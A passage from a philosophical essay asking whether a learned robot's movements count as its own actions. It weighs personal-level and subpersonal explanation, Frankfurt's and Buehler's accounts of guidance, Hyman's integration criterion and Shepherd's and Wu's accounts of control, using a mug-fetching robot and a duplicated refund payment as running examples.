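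According to de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, Bermúdez also worries that drawing a sharp line between the levels encourages people to eliminate the personal level. If the mechanical account is complete without the personal one, someone may conclude that the personal one is unnecessary. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble answer that the mechanical account is not complete by itself, because scientists need to know what an agent is doing before they can tell which facts about its mechanism matter. They also approve of Susan Hurley's view that the levels depend on each other and that neither can be reduced to the other.

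Robert Rupert raises a more radical objection in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*. He lists a dozen properties that philosophers have associated with the personal level, including being conscious, belonging to the whole organism, and rationalising action, and argues that a list of contrasting properties doesn't establish a level. Statues and train cars differ in many ways, for example, but there is no statue level of reality. Rupert thinks we should accept a personal level only if the best scientific models of behaviour include one, and he finds that they don't. Beliefs and conscious states may well appear in those models, but they would appear alongside the processes that philosophers call subpersonal rather than at a higher level.

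Rupert tests this on an experiment that Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham published in 2007. Volunteers watched a dot circle a clock face and pressed a button whenever they liked. They then marked where the dot had been when they formed the intention to press or, in other trials, when they moved. At the moment of the press or 200 milliseconds later, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the pre-supplementary motor area, a brain region that becomes active before voluntary movements. Compared with sham pulses, real ones led volunteers to place the intention, on average, 9 to 16 milliseconds earlier and the movement 9 to 14 milliseconds later.

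The researchers proposed that the brain estimates the time of an event by combining several signals and giving the less reliable ones less weight. The pulse makes one signal noisier. Discounting that signal makes the estimated time of the intention earlier, because the signal comes late among those used to time the intention, and makes the estimated time of the movement later, because it comes early among those used to time the movement. The paper's title includes the words "experienced", "intention" and "action", yet Rupert finds only signals and estimates in the model. He doesn't treat the findings as definitive, and uses the experiment to show what a typical model in the field contains.

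One might object that the volunteers had to understand the instructions and decide when to press. Rupert replies that models of understanding and attention will contain only more mechanisms. Hornsby could accept this, since she never proposed the personal level as part of scientific models. She argues that her view frees scientists from having to look inside the brain for structures that mirror a person's reasoning. Rupert grants that his argument will not persuade philosophers who reject naturalism altogether, but says that few philosophers of mind today do.

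Rupert's case is strong against philosophers who want armchair claims about persons to constrain what scientists find. It is weaker on whether a movement was the person's own doing. If the magnetic pulse had made a volunteer's finger twitch against the button, that would obviously have differed from the volunteer pressing it, and a model of how volunteers estimate times isn't meant to explain that difference.

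### Frogs, circle-catchers and robots

Even if the personal level exists, it may apply only to persons. Hornsby accepts a general distinction between an animal and its parts, but treats the personal distinction as a special case, suited to beings whom we explain by their needs, desires, intentions and beliefs. She excludes machines such as her word processor, which behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop but, in her view, does not believe anything. Dennett's later view, by contrast, allows us to treat anything as a rational agent if this helps us predict it, including thermostats and the subsystems of a brain. But whole agents and their parts both pass this test, so we cannot use it to decide whether a movement belongs to the robot or only to its wrist controller.

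McDowell's example of a frog suggests that the distinction can apply to animals that aren't persons. A frog shoots out its tongue to catch what it sees as a fly, and neural circuits explain how the sight of the fly leads to the movement. Because a frog isn't a person, McDowell's account suggests a "froggy" and a "sub-froggy" level. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble treat the reference to persons as accidental and extend the idea to artificial agents. In their view, an agent-level explanation describes how an agent deals with its environment, and a subpersonal one describes the physical or computational conditions that make this possible.

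De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. It slides left and right along a line while circles and diamonds fall from above. It has seven range sensors, five neurons that process their signals, and two more that drive its motion. An evolutionary algorithm selected for agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds, and the best of them succeeded more than 97% of the time. Beer analysed this agent mathematically and found no circle detector or diamond detector inside it. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble read him as concluding that a science of such agents can do without agent-level descriptions.

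They accept Beer's mathematics but reject that conclusion. Beer set out to explain how the agent catches circles, and a reader who had only his equations would find it very hard to discover that it does. "It catches circles" describes what the whole agent does in its surroundings, not an item in the network, so it can be true even if nothing inside the agent stands for a circle.

The mug robot passes this test. "It turned its hand because the handle pointed the wrong way" refers to the mug, the handle and the task, and it makes sense of joint targets that would otherwise be mere numbers. The explanation doesn't require a separate internal decision to rotate the wrist, so it works even for a robot with a single policy. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble hold that coming from an adaptive evolutionary process is enough to make something an agent, and leave open whether it is necessary. Training by reward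 is a plausible substitute because, like evolution, it changes a system according to how well the system's behaviour succeeds.

But passing the test doesn't establish much. Beer's agent moves left because a circle is falling on its left and evolution favoured catching circles. That gives it a task, but not a reason, from its own standpoint, to do it. The robot might likewise act without acting for a reason. The test also doesn't clearly exclude the robot's soft fingertips. An engineer can say that they squash in order to hold the handle, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble allow that functional explanations work for parts as well as for whole agents.

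In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses the terms "individual" and "subindividual", which apply to animals as well as persons. He holds that perceptual states belong to the individual, but the transformations that form them do not. When a woman sees a mug, the seeing is hers, while her visual system processes the light intensities. A state can belong to the individual without being conscious. Burge connects the two levels in a sentence that Rupert quotes: "Individuals perceive as a result of perceptual states' being formed in their perceptual systems."

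In the mug case, this suggests that if the robot perceives the handle at all, the perceiving is the robot's and the processing of pixels is not. By analogy, turning the hand would be the robot's doing, and calculating the torques would not. Burge's claim is about perception, so extending it to action needs a separate defence. The distinction is also hard to apply to an end-to-end policy, which may have no identifiable state where image processing ends and perception of the handle begins.

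Rupert objects that Burge claims to know a priori that perceiving is a state of the individual, when this is for science to find out. He adds that grammar can't settle the matter, because we can turn any fact about a part into a fact about the whole. If cells in Joe's retina are firing, then Joe is in the state of having his retinal cells fire. We can likewise say that the robot is in the state of having a current in its wrist motor, but we learn nothing from this about what the robot does.

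### From "subpersonal" to "not the agent's"

The view that only a learned agent's decisions are its actions often rests on a short argument. In the mug case it runs as follows:

1. Processes in the movement policy and the joint controllers produce the turn of the hand.
2. Those processes are subpersonal.
3. Therefore, the turn of the hand is not the robot's action.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises concern what produces the movement, not whose doing it is. The argument needs a further premise that what subpersonal processes produce cannot also be the agent's doing.

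This premise is easy to overlook because "execution" can mean either the calculation of joint targets or the movement that results. Fodor's remark about operations that people never do is plausible for the calculation. A person doesn't compute the activity of her motor neurons when she picks up a cup, but she does pick up the cup. Similarly, "execution is subpersonal" may well be true of the calculation, and the turn of the hand may still be the robot's action.

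The robot is the whole to which its components belong. A defender of the missing premise might say that the components already account for the entire movement, so the robot has nothing left to contribute, but this treats the robot as one more component. Ryle described a visitor who has seen all the buildings in Oxford and then asks where the university is. Someone who has traced the signal from the camera to the wrist motor and then asks what the robot added makes a similar mistake.

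The premise is also too strong, since it would rule out people's bodily actions along with the robot's. Burge's account of perception gives a model of how the premise can fail, because it holds that processes in the visual system produce states that belong to the individual. People may be an exception because they have minds and robots don't, but then the robot's lack of a mind would keep the movement from being its action, and the argument would not depend on the processes being subpersonal.

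Rupert rejects the personal level, so on his view the argument can't be stated in these terms, because a subpersonal level requires a personal level above it. He still speaks of a person's actions. He tentatively identifies the self with the whole cognitive system, an integrated collection of mechanisms that contribute in overlapping groups to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. A controller that helps a robot fetch mugs, open doors and wipe tables could then be part of the robot's self, rather than merely a mechanism inside it.

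In the refund case, the second premise is doubtful as well. A process is subpersonal only if it goes on inside the agent, so calling the automatic retry subpersonal assumes that the runtime is part of the agent. If the runtime is outside the agent, then something other than the agent made the second payment, and we don't need the personal/subpersonal distinction to explain why the payment is not the agent's doing.

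But an agent does not do everything its parts produce. Digestion takes place inside a person, but she doesn't perform it. The squashing of the robot's fingertips seems similar. Digestion, the squashing of the fingertips and the learned turn of the hand all have subpersonal explanations, so the level of explanation cannot separate what an agent does from what merely happens inside it. Denis Buehler looks for the difference in an executive system through which the agent guides its activity, while Ellen Fridland argues that the fine control in skilled movement is itself intelligent.

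## Guidance by the agent as a whole

Digestion and reaching for a cup both serve a person's ends and adjust to what happens along the way, but only reaching is an action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained the difference by saying that a person guides her reach but not her digestion. He objected to the causal theory of action because it identifies an action by what came before it. *Explicating agency* (Buehler, 2023) traces the idea of guidance to this objection. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it occurs, so his account covers the execution of an action, which the causal theory neglects.

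### Frankfurt's two problems

Many processes have a purpose even though no agent guides them. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which helps her see, but she doesn't widen them. Similarly, the robot's camera may raise its exposure as the kitchen gets darker. Frankfurt therefore thought a theory of action had to explain both what guided behaviour is and when the agent guides it, rather than a local process in the agent's body.

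Frankfurt held that when behaviour is guided, a causal mechanism is ready to correct it if something pushes it off course. He denied that we normally guide this mechanism. In his view, its activity when we act is our guidance of what we do. This avoids a regress in which the agent would have to guide the mechanism, then guide that guiding, and so on. If he is right, the robot can guide the turn of its hand without also guiding the controller that works out the torques.

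The mechanism need not intervene at every moment. In a commentary on Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Sebastian Watzl recalls Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but he is still guiding it, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so effectively.

Frankfurt thought that animals can guide their movements too. A spider moves its legs when it walks, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the movements merely happen to the spider. The boy is like the remote operator who turns the robot's hand with a joystick. Spiders probably don't deliberate or form plans, so the example suggests that a robot could guide its movements without doing either.

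Frankfurt made less progress in explaining when guidance comes from the agent. He supposed that the activity of some mechanism amounts to the agent's guidance, but he did not identify the mechanism.

### Buehler's dilemma

Buehler (2022) argues in *Agential capacities* that neither of the main traditions in the philosophy of action has filled this gap. In one of his examples, a barista reaches past a coffee machine for a large mug, and may change the path of his hand in mid-air if the mug slides off the shelf. The barista coordinates the parts of his body, combines what he sees with his sense of where his arm is, and corrects for disturbances. This coordination is part of what the reach consists in, rather than a further act. A theory of guidance has to explain both how the coordination comes about and why it is the barista's.

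Causal theorists can at least sketch how an agent's guidance comes about. To rule out deviant causation, John Bishop, Alfred Mele and others proposed that an intention both starts and sustains a movement. In their view, the intention sends instructions to the motor system, and a feedback mechanism compares sensory signals with what the person intended and corrects any deviation.

Buehler objects that this doesn't explain why the corrections are the agent's. Thermostats and the endocrine system also work by feedback. Even if such a feedback loop helped carry out someone's intention, it would be doubtful that its corrections were her guidance. Bishop adds that the mechanism must connect to the agent's "central" states, but he doesn't say what makes a state central. The same difficulty arises for the PD controller in the robot's wrist, which corrects the joint angle much as a thermostat corrects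 the temperature.

David Velleman, another causal theorist, tried to restore the agent's role by identifying the agent with a particular motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Buehler replies that much of what people do is not so sophisticated. Velleman's proposal also only adds another cause at the start of the action, but the question was about how the action is carried out.

Primitivists begin with the agent instead. Jennifer Hornsby, Helen Steward, and Maria Alvarez and John Hyman hold that to act is to exercise a capacity of the whole agent, and that this capacity need not appear in the explanations of natural science. Some of them mean a general capacity to act, while Hornsby favours specific ones, such as the capacity to walk or to reach. On this view, the barista is active throughout his reach, but only because the theory defines the capacity as one for acting. According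 to Buehler, primitivists haven't explained how we could find out which capacities an agent has. They also haven't explained how exercising one coordinates the visual and motor systems.

Hornsby could answer, as she does about the passenger boarding a bus, that the second demand belongs to physiology. This reply works better for people than for robots, because nobody doubts that the passenger is an agent, whereas whether the robot has any capacity to act is in dispute. Saying that the robot turned its hand by exercising its capacity to turn its hand would not settle that dispute.

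Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, finds a related gap in recent theories that reject Davidson's view of reasons as causes. They appear not to explain what it is for an agent to control its behaviour. Baril builds an account from another of Frankfurt's ideas, that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt thought that an agent endorses the desire she acts on. Baril requires only a disposition to endorse it, because requiring an actual endorsement leads to a regress. He also understands endorsement in terms of dialogue rather than reflection on oneself. A robot that only turns images into joint positions can't take a position on its own behaviour, so on Baril's view it would have no agential control, however well it corrected its reach.

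### The executive system

Buehler keeps the primitivists' idea of a capacity to guide, but turns to psychology to find out what it consists of. His answer is that in human beings the executive system constitutes this capacity. This is a psychological system that controls other systems, such as those for perception, memory and movement. *Agential capacities* describes it by four functions:

- **Switching** activates the abilities and information that a task requires.
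- **Maintenance** keeps relevant information in working memory, which has room for about four items.
- **Resource allocation** strengthens whichever processes help with the task.
- **Inhibition** suppresses distractions and habitual responses, and takes about 500 to 750 milliseconds to have its full effect.

His case study is visual attention, where psychologists distinguish active shifts from passive ones. A birdwatcher looking for a robin moves her attention from branch to branch, but a bright flash would capture it whether she wanted it to or not. According to the leading theories, both kinds of shift depend on a priority map, a representation in the brain that gives each location in the scene a value, and attention goes to the location with the highest value.

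Two systems influence these values. The exogenous system responds to things that stand out and shifts attention within about 120 milliseconds. The endogenous system shifts attention according to goals and expectations, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Psychologists often call endogenous shifts voluntary, so it would be natural to identify a person's guidance with the endogenous system.

*Explicating agency* gives two reasons not to. First, the exogenous system can help with a search a person is guiding. If she is looking for a green diamond among red ones, the green one stands out, so she finds it faster. Second, the endogenous system can get in her way. After she has searched for green diamonds many times, they still attract her attention when she is looking for a red circle.

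Buehler concludes that guidance lies in how the executive system regulates these influences. When the birdwatcher starts her search, the executive system puts an image of a robin into her working memory and keeps it there. If she is also thinking of a yellow warbler, yellow flowers will tend to attract her attention. The executive system can then strengthen the image of the robin or suppress the flowers' influence.

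Christian Olivers and Martin Eimer tested part of this account in 2011. They asked volunteers to memorise a colour for a later test and to find a tilted line among distractors, one of which had the memorised colour. This distractor slowed the search by 30 milliseconds when volunteers could predict which task came next, and by 65 milliseconds when they couldn't. The explanation is that volunteers who knew the order could give the search priority, while the others had to keep both tasks ready.

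Such results might show only that executive control accompanies guidance, so Buehler uses a test from the philosophy of science to show that it is part of guidance. On this test, a component belongs to a capacity if intervening on either one changes the other. Starting a guided search produces electrical signs of working memory and inhibition in the brain, and filling a person's working memory with something else makes her search slower and easier to disrupt. Damage to the primary visual cortex would also disrupt guided search, but Buehler doesn't count this area as a component because the damage would affect passive shifts of attention too.

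Buehler still has to explain why the executive system's work is the person's own guidance. According to *Agential capacities*, what a whole individual does has two marks. It usually connects with her beliefs, desires and intentions, and it involves coordination across her body. When she walks, her posture suits the movement of her legs, but when a doctor taps her knee, only the leg jerks. Buehler holds that the executive system helps produce both marks, and that no other known psychological structure coordinates so many of a person's parts in light of her goals.

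This is more informative than appealing to feedback in general, since a thermostat has neither mark. But when Buehler considers why this mechanism rather than another should constitute the agent's guidance, he replies that it is a brute empirical fact. Causal theorists might want to say the same of their feedback mechanisms. Buehler has the advantage of having identified a particular mechanism and a way to test the claim.

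Mark Fortney, commenting on Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention*, worries that the executive system is no clearer than the guidance it is supposed to explain. He quotes Alan Baddeley, a psychologist who helped introduce the idea, describing the original version as virtually a little man in the head. Buehler answers that psychologists have since divided the system into functions they can measure separately.

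Peter Fazekas doubts that people guide their attention at all, since it always goes to whatever has the highest priority. He compares an executive system that merely improves the target's chances of attracting attention to a mountain guide who checks whether it is the right summit after the party has climbed it. Buehler responds that the guide has only a drawing of the peak and has to find it in fog, and that the system does well under these conditions. His reply is convincing, because nobody could guide a search if guidance required knowing in advance where the target is.

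A bigger limitation is that Buehler's argument covers only attention. He believes it extends to other kinds of action, but he allows that some other system might constitute a capacity to guide bodily movement. When a person picks up an apple, her motor system represents the angle each finger should reach. Buehler thinks many of these representations are states of that system alone, not of the person. If so, the robot's joint targets would not be its own states either, though turning its hand could still be something the robot does.

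### Integration and coherence

Hyman has since proposed that a change in a human body is the doing of the whole human being, rather than just of her parts, only if it results from the integrated operation of her cognitive and motor systems. She need not intend the change, since people duck, adjust their posture and talk in their sleep without intending to. Hyman has to distinguish what the whole human being does from what her parts do because, as *On Action and Integration* (Bianchi, 2025) explains, he holds that to act is simply to cause a change, so that even cyanide acts when it poisons someone.

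Hyman applies the same idea to other complex agents. A spider's web-spinning is the spider's own doing because its sensory and motor systems work together. A university has the power to award degrees although none of its offices, exam boards or lecturers has that power alone.

Bianchi argues that Hyman's criterion for human beings excludes some things that people do. Doing a sum in one's head is an action, but the motor system doesn't have to contribute to it. If Hyman dropped the reference to the motor system, the criterion would wrongly count the combining of an object's features into a single representation, which cognitive systems do but a person doesn't. The original criterion also includes things that people don't do. When someone sees a snake, cognitive and motor processes together produce the bodily changes of fear, but the person doesn't produce them.

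Bianchi's remedy is to require that the executive system do the integrating. He thinks this still covers automatic reactions such as ducking. In a boxing match, for example, working memory keeps track of the opponent, and inhibition blocks the reflex to close one's eyes. This is plausible for a boxer who expects a punch, but less so for someone who ducks an unexpected ball, since executive inhibition takes half a second or more to have its full effect.

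Another kind of unity concerns an agent's goals. Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms to prevent one of their actions from undermining what they are trying to achieve with another. At a buffet, Shea wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends' respect. If he doesn't weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, he will be worse at achieving either.

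Theories that attribute goals on the basis of behaviour require some coherence, because they need a coherent pattern of behaviour to interpret. Theories that look for real representations of goals inside a system do not, since a system could contain any number of conflicting ones, but Shea thinks they should. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and holds that systems need more of it as their ways of choosing and controlling behaviour grow more complex.

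Both opening cases involve a failure of coherence. Suppose the robot has a standing goal of not breaking things as well as the goal of bringing the mug. If its planner takes account of both goals but its movement policy learned only to grasp, the robot will keep knocking over glasses. In the refund case, the automatic retry defeated the model's aim of paying the customer what she was owed. A check for earlier payments would have made the whole system more coherent, assuming the runtime is part of that system.

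### A single policy

These criteria give different results for a robot in which a single network turns images and an instruction into joint positions, with no higher-level system coordinating it. The robot's behaviour is guided in Frankfurt's sense, because it compensates for interference. If somebody nudges the arm, the next observation changes and the network issues different targets. But Frankfurt leaves open whether the robot guides the behaviour or only a local process within it does.

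The robot also meets the criterion that Hyman applies to spiders, because its sensing and movement work together throughout the reach. The criterion distinguishes the turn of the hand from the squashing of the soft fingertips, which involves no sensing. But a thermostat, which connects a sensor to a switch, seems to meet it too. This need not be a problem for Hyman, who counts cyanide as an agent, but it means that meeting the criterion doesn't establish much.

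On Buehler's account, the policy appears to lack the executive functions needed for guidance. If the instruction comes with every image, the policy doesn't have to keep the goal in memory, and if it has learned only one task, it has nothing to switch between. But Buehler does not identify executive functions with a particular part of the brain, and training may have produced something equivalent in the network. An experimenter could place a brightly coloured mug next to the right one and look for activity that suppresses the robot's response to the bright mug. If blocking that activity made the robot reach for the bright mug, but didn't affect its reaches when the right mug was alone, the network would have something like inhibition.

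Watzl raises the simpler possibility that guidance doesn't require a central structure. An agent may guide what it does because its states and skills work together in pursuit of its goal, without any one part coordinating them. Bianchi similarly allows that an anarchist commune might act without an executive, but says we would then need a different account of its agency. Buehler resists Watzl's suggestion because metabolism also coordinates a person's parts without making her an agent. But Watzl specified coordination in pursuit of the individual's goals, which seems to exclude metabolism.

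Such a policy easily meets Shea's requirement if it has only one goal, because no other goal can conflict with it. A policy can also become coherent through training, which Shea accepts as a source of coherence. For instance, if the reward counted both speed and gentleness, training would have fixed a trade-off between them.

### A planner above a movement policy

A robot with a planner looks more like Buehler's human agents. In EmbodiedSkills, choosing the next subgoal resembles switching. The runtime passes the current subgoal to the movement policy with each new image, which resembles maintenance, and rejects movements meant for an earlier subgoal, which resembles inhibition. Nothing clearly corresponds to resource allocation. The other three functions are spread over a planner, a verifier and hand-coded checks, but this may not weaken the comparison, since Buehler cautions against reading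 much into the word "system".

There is also some evidence of the kind his test requires. Removing the checks between movements sharply lowered the success rate, so interfering with the regulation did interfere with the behaviour. This alone doesn't show that the regulation constitutes guidance, because covering the camera would lower the success rate too. As with damage to the visual cortex, we would need to know whether the effect was specific to movements that the robot guides.

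Issuing subgoals isn't enough for a planner to guide the robot's movements. Frankfurt's driver guides the coasting car because he could brake or steer at any moment. A planner that issues the subgoal "grasp the mug" and gets no further information until the grasp is over can't intervene in the reach in this way, so it doesn't guide the turn of the hand. The same is true of the slow top layer of HANDOFF during any single reach. A planner that sees a new image after each short sequence of movements can guide the fetching of the mug as a whole, but not a correction within one of those sequences.

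The robot may still guide the correction, since the planner is only a part of the robot. In people, too, it is the person who guides, not the executive system. The person's guidance consists in the executive system's regulation of other systems, which doesn't require it to specify every detail. In the birdwatcher's case, the executive system keeps an image of a robin in memory, and other processes use the image to work out where she should look next.

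A subgoal can play a similar role. A movement policy may open the hand to fit the handle when the subgoal is "grasp the mug", but steer the hand around the handle when the subgoal is "wipe the counter". If the subgoal shapes the correction in this way, there is a good case that the robot guides the turn of its hand even though its planner does not.

The case is weaker for movements that stay the same whatever the goal. System 0 keeps Helix 02 upright whether the robot is carrying a mug or a plate, and its small balance corrections are more like a pupil widening. But when the robot lifts a dishwasher door with its foot, the upper layers rely on System 0 as part of the task, so its corrections contribute to something the robot is guiding, just as the exogenous system can contribute to a guided search.

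A separate planner creates a further problem, which Buehler's *Skilled guidance* takes from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd. Unless we can explain how a skilled person guides her action through her motor system, we risk attributing "two centers of agency" to her. The risk is more obvious in a robot whose planner and movement policy were trained separately. If the planner moved on to the fridge while the hand was still reaching for the mug, the robot would be working against itself and, by Shea's standard, would be less of an agent. EmbodiedSkills checks for outdated movements, which is a modest way to prevent this.

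### Beyond primates

If we judge robots by whether they have an executive system, we are holding them to a standard taken from primate psychology. A robot without one may be a different kind of agent. Buehler does not claim that every agent needs an executive system, and *Explicating agency* explicitly allows that other organisms may guide their activities without one. But he criticises other theories of action for excluding animals such as sharks and ants, so he needs to say more about agents that may lack such a system. Bianchi cites evidence of something like an executive system in some birds and in crocodilians, but it is unclear whether spiders have one, and jellyfish may not have a psychology.

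*Guidance of Visual Attention* therefore ends by conjecturing more broadly that control by an individual's central structures partly constitutes the individual's own guidance. Central structures are whatever has the function of integrating and coordinating the individual's subsystems. They need not be psychological, and in a single-celled organism such as a ciliate, the outer membrane might qualify. In support, Buehler argues that all known agents seem to have such structures and that evolution would have favoured them. He adds that something must unify an agent's different abilities for the result to be a single agent's act.

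The conjecture avoids favouring primates, but it is much less definite than the account of the executive system. It doesn't specify which kinds of coordination count, and some, such as metabolism, don't. For humans, Buehler can settle this by experiment because there is wide agreement on the clear cases. A birdwatcher guides her attention when she searches for a bird but not when a flash captures it, so psychologists can study how the two cases differ. There is no comparable agreement on which movements robots guide. We can describe the planner, verifier and checks of EmbodiedSkills as a central structure, but that doesn't show that the movements they regulate are the robot's own. Shepherd's account of control doesn't require finding such a structure, because it concerns how reliably an agent's behaviour matches its plan.

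## Control as matching a plan

Joshua Shepherd developed his account of control partly to repair the causal theory of action. That theory needs a way to exclude deviant causation, in which an intention brings about the intended result by the wrong route. *The contours of control* (Shepherd 2014) proposes to solve this problem by first explaining what control is, and *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) develops the proposal at book length.

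### Success by the wrong route

In an example from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the glass to fall, but he didn't knock it over intentionally. Something similar would happen to a robot if forming a plan to grasp a mug overloaded its computer, its arm lost power and dropped, and its gripper happened to land around the handle.

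In these cases, the trouble arises between the plan and the movement, but it can also arise after the movement. Davidson imagined a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the intended victim.

Shepherd adds the case of Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run. In practice, he hits the tee more often than the ball. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, swings hard with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. This case involves no shaking hand or intervening pigs, but the home run is still luck because, Shepherd argues, Frankie couldn't do it again. If the pitch had been slightly faster or an inch higher, he would probably have missed.

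### Plans and how behaviour matches them

Shepherd understands control as a match between what an agent does and what it plans. He uses "plan-state" for any mental state, or package of states, that meets three requirements:

- It represents something as to be done, and so sets a goal.
- It moves the agent towards that goal, at least partly because its content sets out a way to get there.
- It is a state of the agent, not of one of the agent's subsystems.

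Intentions are the obvious example of plan-states, but Shepherd allows that urges and some emotional states may qualify too. A plan-state need not resemble a sentence, since people may also plan with mental images or something like maps. But a picture of the goal alone isn't enough, because a plan also has to include the means of reaching it.

Following Myles Brand, Shepherd describes a plan as a set of behaviour types, an order that shows which depend on which, and one or more goals. Two people can follow the same cake recipe but have different plans because their goals differ. If one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe, only the first person's plan fails when the cake is bad. The ordered subgoals that the planner writes in EmbodiedSkills have roughly this structure.

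Behaviour can match a plan more or less closely. Becky, a basketball player, intends a shot that touches only the net. If the ball hits the rim and the backboard before going in, her control is imperfect but considerable. She has less control if the ball bounces out, and even less if it misses the rim.

On Shepherd's view, an agent controls only what its plan represents as furthering the plan. He discusses a sniper who knows that his shot will alert the enemy but doesn't aim to alert them. The sniper doesn't alert them intentionally, because alerting them isn't part of his plan. Likewise, the robot in the mug case knocked over the glass but didn't exercise control in doing so, because its plan didn't include that.

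We could first define an agent's control as the degree to which its behaviour matches its plan, provided that the plan causes the behaviour non-deviantly. This definition handles the case of Mele's philosopher, but it may be circular, because "non-deviantly" seems to mean little more than "in a controlled way".

### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd avoids the circle by defining what it is to have control before defining what it is to exercise it. His definition, which he labels PC, concerns an agent J, a plan-state P, a level L of match between behaviour and plan, and a set of circumstances C. J possesses control to degree DR if and only if:

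- P plays a causal role in what J does in every one of the circumstances in C;
- C is well selected; and
- DR is J's success rate at reaching L across C.

A success is any case in which the match is at least as close as L, so

DR = number of circumstances in C in which J reaches L or better ÷ number of circumstances in C

In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a dart in each of 100 circumstances, intending every time to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control is 0.11. Of the 100 darts, 46 land within an inch of the bullseye and 82 within five inches, so his degree of control is 0.46 or 0.82 if those looser matches count. All three figures are correct, each for a different level of match between the throw and his plan.

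The result also depends on what "well selected" means. The set must be large enough that adding cases would barely change the result. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him a degree of 0.5, which is absurd. Whoever selects the set must also specify which conditions stay fixed, which vary and, in some cases, by how much. Beyond that, the choice depends on what we want to find out. An amateur may throw well with his own darts in his own pub and badly anywhere else, while a professional throws well almost everywhere. A set that included only the amateur's pub would hide this difference.

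Shepherd therefore denies that an agent has one basic level of control. Averaging over every set would produce a single number but could hide why the agent succeeds in some conditions and fails in others. He compares having control to a histogram with many dimensions.

He also defines control relative to a goal, so that the agents being compared need to share only the goal, not a whole plan. A professional's plan for hitting the triple twenty may include details of stance and grip that an amateur has never thought of, but we can still compare their success at hitting it. This version is convenient for comparing robots, because two designs may represent the same task very differently.

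### From having control to exercising it

Whether a particular success was deviant depends on the circumstances it happened in. Shepherd builds a set of circumstances similar to those, taking into account everything about the agent and the surroundings that affects the outcome. If Tormund is anxious but well rested, for example, the set has to include both facts. A good performance would look like a fluke if the set fixed only his anxiety, and normal if it fixed only his rest.

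The agent's plan then causes its behaviour non-deviantly if (1) the behaviour matches the plan about as closely as this agent's behaviour normally does across the set, (2) the causal route that produced it leads to such a match often enough across the set, and (3) the plan-state is among the behaviour's causes. An agent exercises control by matching a plan to some degree under these conditions.

This account isn't circular, because what counts as a normal match or a reliable route depends on how often the agent succeeds, and we can count successes without first knowing which were deviant. Frankie's home run is far outside his normal range. The philosopher's shaking hand would usually miss the glass or hit something else, and a robot arm that loses power rarely lands around a mug handle.

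The definition gives less plausible results when almost any movement would carry out the plan. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. The angel's intentions produce random movements, so whenever it intends to fall, it falls. Shepherd accepts that this is non-deviant, because some plans are easy to carry out. By the same reasoning, if Mele's philosopher had his hand so close to the glass that any tremor would topple it, and he planned only to make the glass fall, his shaking would count as non-deviant too. That is harder to accept, because he would still not be in control of his hand.

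A similar dispute concerns a man who wins a bet unless he rolls two sixes. He has 35 chances in 36 of winning, but Mele and Paul Moser deny that he has the control needed to win intentionally, since he can't influence how the dice land. Shepherd replies that we can't require more than reliability, since even an excellent basketball player who has done everything he can to improve his chances sometimes misses. Still, a high success rate may be due more to easy circumstances than to anything the agent does to steer events. Engineers run this risk when they test a robot with the mug always in the same place.

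### Wu's controlled and automatic features

Wayne Wu approaches control differently in *Movements of the Mind* (2023). Psychologists commonly divide processes into controlled and automatic ones, but intentional actions seem to be both. In his *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu explains that a person may reach for a glass intentionally while the details of the movement are automatic. Likewise, someone who intentionally imagines a pink elephant may picture it facing left without having chosen the direction.

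Wu resolves the conflict by applying "controlled" and "automatic" to features of an action rather than to whole processes. *On Automaticity and Control* defines a process as controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and as automatic with respect to that feature otherwise. A single feature can't be both at the same time, but an action has many features, and nobody intends all of them. So every intentional action is partly controlled and partly automatic.

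Assuming the robot in the mug case has intentions, being a reach for the mug is a controlled feature of its movement. The turn of the hand is automatic if the robot intends only to grasp the mug. But if the planner detects that the handle points the wrong way and issues the subgoal "turn the hand to the handle", the turn becomes controlled, although the exact grip angle is still automatic. Wu allows for such changes because he thinks working memory refines an intention as the world changes during an action. Knocking over the glass is automatic throughout, since the robot never intended it.

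Automatic features still belong to something the agent is doing. So if Wu is right, we shouldn't treat the turn of the robot's hand as a mere happening just because the robot didn't intend a particular grip angle. But under his distinction, the well-judged grip angle and the accident with the glass are both automatic.

Shepherd's account can separate fitting the hand to the handle from knocking over the glass, because only the first helps to carry out the plan. He discusses Mele's example of Alice, who intends to mow her lawn but has no specific intention to take each step. Shepherd thinks her steps are still intentional, and his account allows this because they fit her general plan closely enough. The robot's turn of the hand is similar, even if its plan contains only "grasp the mug".

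Shepherd has also criticised Wu's earlier attempt to explain deviant causation. Wu proposed that an agent has control when an intention directs attention so that it links what the agent perceives to an appropriate response. Shepherd objects that attention can malfunction just as intentions can, so Wu assumes what needs explaining by calling the response "appropriate". In a review of Wu's 2023 book, Shepherd asks whether Wu's definitions are the only way to understand control and automaticity, and suggests that writers concerned with other problems may be discussing something else. The two accounts are compatible in that we can ask both which features of the robot's turn came from its intention and how reliably the turn serves the plan.

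### An invented robot in two kitchens

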